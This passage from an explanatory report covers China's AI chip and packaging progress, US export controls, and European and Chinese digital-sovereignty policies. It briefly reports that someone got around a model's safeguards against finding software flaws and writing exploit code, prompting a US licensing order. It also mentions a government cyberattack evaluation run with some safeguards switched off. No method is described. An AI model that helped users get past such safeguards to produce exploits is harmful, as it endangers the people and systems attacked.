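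Packaging joins processors and memory into one working unit. Huawei made its 910C by packaging two older 910B processors together, a method that lets a company build a stronger chip without a better factory. China has long led the world in ordinary chip assembly, but in 2025 its plants still had to adapt to advanced packaging, and Washington had restricted the equipment for it. Jiangsu Changjing, a packaging company, says it has since developed methods for placing chips side by side and stacking them for high-performance computing. Packaging now looks like less of a problem than lithography or memory, although most of the evidence comes from the companies.

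The last obstacle is software. CUDA lets programmers use Nvidia's processors without managing every detail of the hardware, and developers have written most AI models with it. Huawei's equivalent is CANN. In 2025 MERICS found that Huawei's chips crashed often and at random without recovering, and that a model written for one Ascend generation would need significant changes to run on the next. Smaller companies translate CUDA code for their own chips, but they have to keep up with Nvidia's updates, and the translated code runs somewhat slower.

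Support for running models has improved. Volunteers and companies have adapted the open-source project vLLM Ascend to run DeepSeek's V4-Pro on several Huawei systems. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence has built FlagOS, which lets developers write a model once and run it on 35 chips from 21 manufacturers. Training is harder because thousands of processors must work together for weeks, and a single failure can interrupt them all.

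Huawei compensates for weaker processors by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix 384 system contains 384 Ascend 910C chips, while Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 contains 72 processors. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated in April 2025 that Huawei's system could deliver about 300 petaflops (300 quadrillion calculations a second), compared with 180 for Nvidia's, but would draw about 560 kilowatts, compared with 145. By these estimates, Huawei's system uses about 2.3 times as much electricity per calculation.

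Both companies have newer products, but the comparison still illustrates China's problem. Electricity is the smaller part of that problem, because China has plenty, and the authorities offered energy subsidies of up to 50 percent to companies that bought domestic chips (*China's AI Chip Industry Takes Root*). But China is short of chips, and Huawei's method uses a great many of them. Huawei says its clusters will soon link as many as 100,000 chips.

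### Models trained on Chinese chips

In 2025 DeepSeek considered Huawei's Ascend 910C chip inadequate for training, and its attempt to use Huawei chips delayed its next model, according to SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*. Other Chinese companies have since trained large models on domestic hardware. In early December 2026 state-owned China Telecom released a preview of Xing 4.1, which has 285 billion parameters, the values a model adjusts as it learns. The company used 8,192 Ascend 910C chips and Huawei's MindSpore framework for everything from initial training to inference. Its engineers adapted the model's structure to the chips, which let them process 15 to 30 percent more data in a given time, according to a Global Times report cited by Jeong (2026) in *China Speeds Up AI Development with Homegrown Chips*.

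In June, Meituan, China's largest food delivery company, finished training its LongCat 2.0 model on about 50,000 Chinese-made accelerators. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, has also completed the initial training of its Seed-OSS model on domestic chips.

These projects show that the old verdict on the Ascend no longer holds as a general rule, but not yet that Chinese chips are good enough for the best models. By SemiAnalysis's figures, China Telecom's 8,192 chips have the theoretical computing power of only about 2,600 of the Nvidia processors in the GB200 system. As late as September 2026, DeepSeek and other leading Chinese developers still trained largely on Nvidia chips and used more domestic chips to run the trained models. DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs in Inner Mongolia to run its models rather than train them.

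Measurements of the gap between Chinese and American models go out of date quickly. In March 2025, DeepSeek's R1 ranked sixth on Chatbot Arena, where volunteers compare anonymous answers, and five of the top twenty models were Chinese. The research group Epoch AI calculated in January 2026 that the best Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023. Tao relays a CNBC report from late November that the gap could widen through 2027 because of scarcer Nvidia chips and American efforts to stop distillation, in which developers train a model on the output of a stronger one. Xiang Ligang, the analyst who named lithography as a bottleneck, also expects the gap to last because large training clusters are expensive, but he thinks China can match or beat the United States at making useful AI cheap.

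### Have the controls helped or hurt China?

Critics say the controls strengthened Nvidia's Chinese rivals. Brookings' *How overly aggressive bans on AI chip exports to China can backfire* argues that the harder it is to buy American chips, the more China will invest in its own, and that a shortage gives Huawei customers it would not otherwise have. Market shares seem to support this. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, says the company had about 95 percent of the Chinese market before the controls. The brokerage Bernstein estimated Nvidia's share at about 40 percent in 2025, roughly level with Huawei's, and forecast 8 percent for Nvidia and 50 percent for Huawei in 2026.

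Huang has an obvious interest in this argument. Bernstein's forecast for Nvidia may also prove too low, since ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have reportedly ordered more than 3 million of its less powerful RTX Pro 5500 cards, worth over $35 billion at list price. A more serious problem is that Washington permitted H200 sales for most of 2026, so Beijing's own limits must explain much of Nvidia's decline that year. Beijing might eventually have imposed those limits anyway. The American controls probably had more effect in the years before, when they led Chinese companies to conclude that they could not count on Nvidia.

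Supporters of the controls reply that Huawei cannot make enough chips for its market share to matter much. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China’s AI Chip Deficit* assumes that Huawei would produce 800,000 AI chips in 2025, twice the highest public estimate, then 2 million in 2026 and 4 million in 2027. Even then, Huawei's chips would provide only about 5 percent as much total computing power as Nvidia's in 2025, 4 percent in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. The percentage falls because Nvidia is improving its chips and making more of them. The comparison overstates the shortage inside China, since Chinese companies would have bought only part of Nvidia's worldwide output. It is better evidence that Huawei cannot soon replace Nvidia outside China.

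Yan Junjie, the founder of the start-up MiniMax, said in December 2026 that a lack of computing power had been the greatest constraint on the company's M4 model, which he rated 50 out of 100. MiniMax had redesigned the whole system, from the model's structure down to the hardware, to get more out of the chips it had. Even Wei Shaojun, vice chairman of the China Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents the domestic industry, has said that imported chips could ease the pressure on AI research.

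By the end of October 2026, a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan on the unofficial market, about three times as much as a year earlier, and sellers asked over 20 million yuan for one with Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips. The Blackwell price reflects American controls, but the H200 price is weaker evidence of their effect because by then Beijing was holding back the supply.

Both sides have a point, partly because the controls have different effects. The ban on Nvidia's best processors creates demand for Chinese chips, while the bans on lithography machines and memory prevent Chinese manufacturers from fully meeting it. A government that wanted only to slow Huawei would therefore have most reason to keep the equipment restrictions. Selling the H200 to China would ease the shortage for Chinese developers but take business from Huawei, so the effect on self-reliance depends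 on whether Beijing allows the imports.

Evasion of the controls has eased the shortage by an uncertain amount. The Straits Times describes the number of advanced Nvidia chips smuggled into China as modest. American prosecutors allege that a Thai company helped route chips to Alibaba (The Next Web's *US moves to close the loophole*), and investigators suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore company, of diverting others. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) reported that Megaspeed also rented computing power to Chinese companies from data centers in Southeast Asia. Renting did not require moving chips into China, and Chinese import officials had no say in it.

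Under the November rule, data centers that already provide such services above the threshold have until mid-February 2027 to obtain a license, or they risk losing future supplies. Chinese developers who lose their rented chips will need replacements at home, but Huawei cannot meet existing demand, and Beijing decides how many of the H200s in Hong Kong may enter the mainland.

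## How other governments borrow from the Chinese model and reject it

Users in countries allied with the United States, like Chinese companies, depend on decisions in Washington for access to AI. In June 2026 the US government required licenses before foreigners could use two of the most advanced American models, and users in allied countries lost access to both without warning. European governments had already been planning to reduce such dependence. They call this goal digital sovereignty, a broad term for control over the digital technology and data on which a society depends. The term sounds like the name of the Chinese doctrine, and some of the measures resemble Chinese ones, but Europe and China place very different limits on state power.

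### Europe's declaration and its draft law

Representatives of all 27 EU member states signed the *Declaration for European Digital Sovereignty* at a summit in Berlin on 18 November 2025. It defines digital sovereignty as the ability of member states to regulate their digital infrastructure, data and technologies, and also the ability of individuals, businesses and institutions to act independently "without undue reliance on external actors". The first part of this definition is close to the Chinese doctrine. The second gives citizens and companies a share in sovereignty, whereas in the Chinese doctrine they are subject to it. The signatories also want civil society, academics and companies to take part in governance, as in the multistakeholder model that China has opposed.

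The governments call self-sufficiency "neither realistic nor desirable" and deny that they are protectionists. But in a footnote, France and Germany rejected the wording that Europe should strengthen its sovereignty "in an open manner". The declaration has no legal force. French President Emmanuel Macron told the summit that Europe had to stop relying on American and Chinese technology companies and build its own champions, according to TRT World's *Germany, France push EU to secure digital sovereignty* (2025).

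Europe depends mainly on the United States for digital technology. It imports more than 80 percent of its digital services, infrastructure and intellectual property, according to Blancato (2026) in *EU Tech Sovereignty Package*. In cloud computing, where customers rent computing power and software over a network, European providers' share of their home market fell from 29 percent in 2017 to 15 percent in 2022 and has not recovered. Three foreign companies hold more than 70 percent of that market.

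These cloud figures come from the European Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026), a draft law that the Commission, the EU's executive, proposed on 3 June 2026. The Commission has two fears: that foreign laws could force providers to hand over European data, and that a foreign government could interrupt the service. Chinese officials have long had the same fears about American technology. The Commission's answer is to sort cloud services into four levels of assurance. Simmons & Simmons' *Outline on the proposal for the Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA)* describes the lower two, and Inside Global Tech's *The EU Cloud and AI Development Act in depth* (2026) the strictest:

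- Level 1: the provider has a legal base in the EU, keeps customer data there and follows basic rules on security and subcontractors.
- Level 2: the provider adds safeguards against influence from countries outside the EU.
- Level 3: no foreign country or company controls the provider, unless the Commission has accepted that country's safeguards.
- Level 4: the same rule applies without exceptions. The provider must also hold a high-grade security certificate and show that no foreign body effectively controls the design or maintenance of its software.

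Each member state would assess which public activities matter to public order, such as defense, justice and policing. Bodies responsible for those activities could buy only services at levels 2 to 4, while all other bodies would need at least level 1. Authorities comparing bids would also give credit for European content, but the Commission suggests at most 15 points out of 120. Private companies in important sectors could choose to carry out similar assessments.

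Under a World Trade Organization agreement, the EU has promised foreign suppliers access to public contracts, but the agreement allows exceptions to protect public order. The Commission therefore ties the stricter levels to that purpose.

The proposal still needs the approval of both the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, to become law. European Parliament Research's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026) classed it as legislation in progress on 18 November 2026 and noted complaints, mostly from outside the EU, that it discriminates. Euronews' *EU lawmakers seek to boost Europe's cloud and AI infrastructure* (2026) reported that members of the Parliament want it to increase Europe's control over essential technologies and help European companies compete.

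Other critics think the draft is too weak. In *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal*, Irion (2026) and Zuzanna Warso of the think tank Open Future expect it to preserve the status quo. About 70 percent of public activities would stay at level 1, and level 2 would still leave room for large American cloud providers. They also object that the assessment leaves out hardware. A cloud service could therefore reach Europe's highest level while running entirely on Nvidia chips, which is the clearest contrast with Chinese policy. The Commission has proposed a separate law to support European chipmaking.

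### European lessons from China

Some Europeans want to go further and build a "EuroStack", a set of European technologies running from chips to applications. In 2025 MERICS examined China's experience and mostly advised against copying it. Beijing accepts a great deal of waste to reach its strategic aims, and the researchers argue that Europe should choose a few priorities rather than pay for a complete stack. Since even China struggled for years to make competitive AI chips, they recommend that Europe build on the parts of the chip supply chain where it is already strong. They consider infrastructure for using AI the most urgent need, and think Europe's industrial data could support smaller, specialized models.

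MERICS also warns that attempts to make AI companies serve nationalist goals rarely succeed, and cites DeepSeek, which succeeded with little state support. The warning applies better to AI models than to chips, since state money helped build the chipmaker SMIC.

The researchers see risks in relying on either American or Chinese suppliers. American hardware could expose Europe to shortages or coercion, while Huawei's chips might be insecure or breach American export controls. European governments must also decide whether to use Chinese models, whose developers have to obey the Communist Party's censorship and security demands. An American cutoff came about a year later, but it affected models rather than hardware.

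### The American offer and the June 2026 controls

American policy toward friendly countries has alternated between rationing AI and promoting it. A Biden administration rule of January 2025 gave eighteen close allies preferential access to advanced chips and capped the computing power that most other countries could import. It also placed the weights of the most advanced closed models under export control for the first time. The Trump administration withdrew the rule before its main obligations took effect.

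Trump's July 2025 executive order, *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack*, told the Commerce Department to support groups of companies that export complete packages of chips, cloud services, models and applications. One of its stated aims is to reduce other countries' dependence on AI from America's adversaries. Buyers get a working system quickly, but the American government can then withhold more of the technology they use.

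On 12 June 2026 the department sent a letter to Anthropic, an American AI developer, requiring a license before any foreign person could use its Mythos and Fable models (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026, *Sovereign by necessity*). Someone had reportedly found a way around the safeguards meant to stop users from having the models find unknown software flaws and write code to exploit them. Anthropic could not quickly separate foreigners from Americans, especially since the order covered foreigners working legally in the United States, so it switched both models off for everyone. Two weeks later the department let some trusted partners use Mythos, the more specialized model, without a license. Foreign users regained access to Fable on 1 July, with tighter safeguards.

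Lawyers noted that the US government had never enforced export controls against access to a running model. It published no criteria and at first made no exception for allies. Macron warned that European governments could not build on models that somebody might switch off overnight. The Commission had published its cloud proposal only nine days before the letter. According to Mondaq's *EU's data sovereignty response to US AI bans*, the suspension did more for the sovereignty agenda than any publicity could have.

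Yet the Commission's assurance levels would have helped little in June, because a European cloud company that offered Fable would have lost it like everyone else. The draft law's provision to give European developers of advanced models more computing power is more relevant, but competing would still be very expensive. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the cost of training a leading model grows two- to three-and-a-half-fold each year, and that the United States and China control about 90 percent of the computing power for such models.

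Woodward and Rogoyski compare the problem with satellite navigation. Washington kept the ability to deny GPS to others in a crisis, so Europe paid for its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance. Allies want a backup for AI for the same reason, but few could afford one at the frontier. For most countries, they recommend a more modest kind of sovereign AI, which a country can run and govern under its own law even if foreigners supply some of it. Such a country would run models on domestic computers, keep control of its data, pool resources with its neighbors and negotiate guarantees of access. It would also keep a reserve of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run.

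The reserve is useful but weaker than what it would replace. In July 2026 British and American government evaluators tested Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on a simulated attack against a company network. It reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the leading American models reached 28.5, although the evaluators had switched off some of the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability.

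### Borrowing and resemblance

The three policies differ most in what limits them:

| | China | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds authority | The central government, under the Communist Party | EU institutions and member states | The federal government, and for exports mainly the Commerce Department |
| Against whom | Foreign governments and suppliers, and critics at home | Mainly dominant foreign suppliers and foreign laws that reach European data | Mainly China, but in June 2026 also users in allied countries |
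| By what means | Filtering, content rules, data localization, state funding, limits on imports | Public procurement, regulation, support for data centers | Export licenses and promotion of American products |
| What limits it | Cost and the need for foreign technology more than courts or rights | Courts, the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, trade commitments | Courts, Congress and constitutional rights, which give foreign users little protection |

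Hogan Lovells' *The EU's Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA)* traces the assurance levels to SecNumCloud, a French certification scheme for cloud services, though several European measures also resemble Chinese ones. Level 1 would keep customer data in the EU, much as China's Cybersecurity Law keeps certain data in China, and the software rule at level 4 is similar to the Chinese standard of "independent and controllable" technology. China's borrowing from Europe is better documented. European law strongly influenced one of China's 2019 drafts on data exports.

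Part of American policy also resembles China's. An executive order of June 2026 created a process for the government to review frontier models before release, and Chinese companies must also submit chatbots to a security assessment. American officials worry about cyberattacks, while Chinese officials worry about political speech as well. There is no sign that either country copied the other.

Vietnam is a stronger case of borrowing from China. The American civil liberties group Freedom House reported in *Freedom on the Net 2018* that Vietnamese officials had attended a Chinese training course and that Vietnam had introduced a cybersecurity law closely resembling China's the following year. The timing suggests, but doesn't prove, that the course led to the law.

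### China's offer to other countries

China has also applied its doctrine to AI diplomacy. The Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi announced in October 2023, asks AI suppliers to respect the sovereignty and laws of the countries they serve, and opposes using AI to interfere in other states' internal affairs. It also opposes technological monopolies and one-sided measures that disrupt the AI supply chain. Some American allies have had reason to share this complaint since June 2026.

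The organizers of the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen made open source the theme of the November 2026 meeting. According to *Chinese premier calls for people-centered internet development amid AI advances* (2026), Premier Li Qiang promised technology transfer and help with digital infrastructure for developing countries, and opposed a "digital iron curtain". About 1,800 delegates from 138 countries and regions attended. Yolanda Díaz, Spain's second deputy prime minister, called for "open-source and inclusive AI", according to Xinhua's *World Internet Conference Wuzhen Summit opens with shared vision* (2026). Tao and Yin (2026), in *China champions open AI co-op at Wuzhen Summit*, quote other foreign guests who admired Chinese technology and wanted Beijing and Washington to cooperate. Both accounts appeared in Chinese state media, which had little reason to quote skeptics.

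China's own conduct does not fit Li's slogan well. The authorities block Hugging Face, keep out foreign chatbots and hold back American chips in Hong Kong. A defender of the doctrine could reply that a country may close its own market but not cut off another's, which is consistent with what Xi said in 2015. But for a Chinese developer who wants foreign models, the effect is much the same as if another country had cut off access. According to MERICS, many Chinese companies also release slightly older models and keep their best ones closed.

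Even so, the offer has practical value. In Uganda, the former Google scientist Ernest Mwebaze used Alibaba's open-weight model Qwen to build Sunflower, which gives farmers weather information and farming advice in local languages. Xinhua reports that Mwebaze chose Qwen because it handled Ugandan languages better, cost less and was easier to adapt, which are all reasons unrelated to sovereignty.

Sunflower's developers nevertheless gain some independence from this choice. If they run their copy of the model on computers they control, Alibaba cannot withdraw it as Anthropic withdrew Fable. They can also adapt it without asking permission. But they still need processors, which Uganda would have to import, and they rely on Alibaba for better versions.

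Governments that use open-weight models can't fully inspect them. MERICS points out that developers usually keep the training data and code private, so users can build on a model but can't recreate it or check the data for bias. This matters more when a model is used to teach history than when it is used to forecast the weather.

Beijing could also stop Chinese companies from releasing new models. Woodward and Rogoyski warn that countries using Chinese models as insurance against Washington would be exposed if Beijing changed its mind, for instance after someone used the models to attack Chinese interests. Sunflower would keep working, but it would fall behind newer models. If another suitable open-weight model existed, Sunflower's developers could move to it and take their Ugandan language data with them. Qwen therefore makes them less dependent than a rented model would, and competition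 among suppliers of open-weight models would reduce their dependence further.

### Arguments about the word and the goal

European talk of sovereignty may make it easier for authoritarian governments to defend censorship. Chinese commentators already cite the EU's data protection law when critics object to Chinese controls. They could also cite the Berlin declaration, whose signatories treat disinformation as a matter of digital sovereignty. Verfassungsblog's *EU's Digital Sovereignty and the Rights-Based Imperative* (2025) criticizes the signatories for not explicitly mentioning fundamental rights.

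Defenders of the European policy can answer that democratic limits make it different from China's. People and companies can challenge EU measures in court, and the Commission had to assess its cloud proposal against the Charter of Fundamental Rights. The four assurance levels don't determine what Europeans may read or publish. This answer is convincing as a defence of the policy but less convincing as a defence of the word "sovereignty", because another government can adopt the term without allowing such court challenges. European governments could easily make the difference clearer by naming the rights that limit their policy in their declarations.

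Singh and Sengupta (2025) argue in *Sovereign AI* that full self-sufficiency is unattainable, so sovereignty in AI can only be a matter of degree. The United States imports critical minerals for its chips, China relies on foreign semiconductor technology, and Europe relies on American cloud services. They divide sovereignty into control over data, computing power, models and norms (local languages and values), and score each between 0 and 1. In their model, extra spending brings diminishing returns, and weakness in data or computing power also limits control over models.

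They treat openness to foreign technology and research as a separate choice, from 0 for isolation to 1 for full participation. Openness brings benefits that gradually level off, but each increase adds the same amount of risk. Solving their equation for the best level of openness, *O*, gives:

*O* = (1 − *α*)*g* / (*λp*) − 1/*k*

Here *α* is the weight a government gives to sovereignty, *g* and *k* describe the benefits of openness, *p* is the harm from exposure, and *λ* is the government's sensitivity to risk. The formula applies when the result lies between 0 and 1. If a government fears exposure enough, the result falls to zero or below and isolation becomes the best policy, although Singh and Sengupta favor "managed interdependence". The model may also understate the harm of isolation, because openness has no effect in it on a country's own capacities. Chinese model developers, for instance,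 would probably have progressed more slowly without foreign research.

Singh and Sengupta apply the idea to India and the Gulf. India's government has committed about $1.14 billion to computing power and multilingual AI, but the country depends on imported chips and has less control over models than over data. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates can spend more freely. The Saudi state company HUMAIN is developing Arabic models, and the UAE is working with Microsoft and a local company, Core42, on a sovereign cloud for government services. That cloud may keep Emirati data under Emirati law, but the US government can still restrict what runs on it as long as it relies on American technology.
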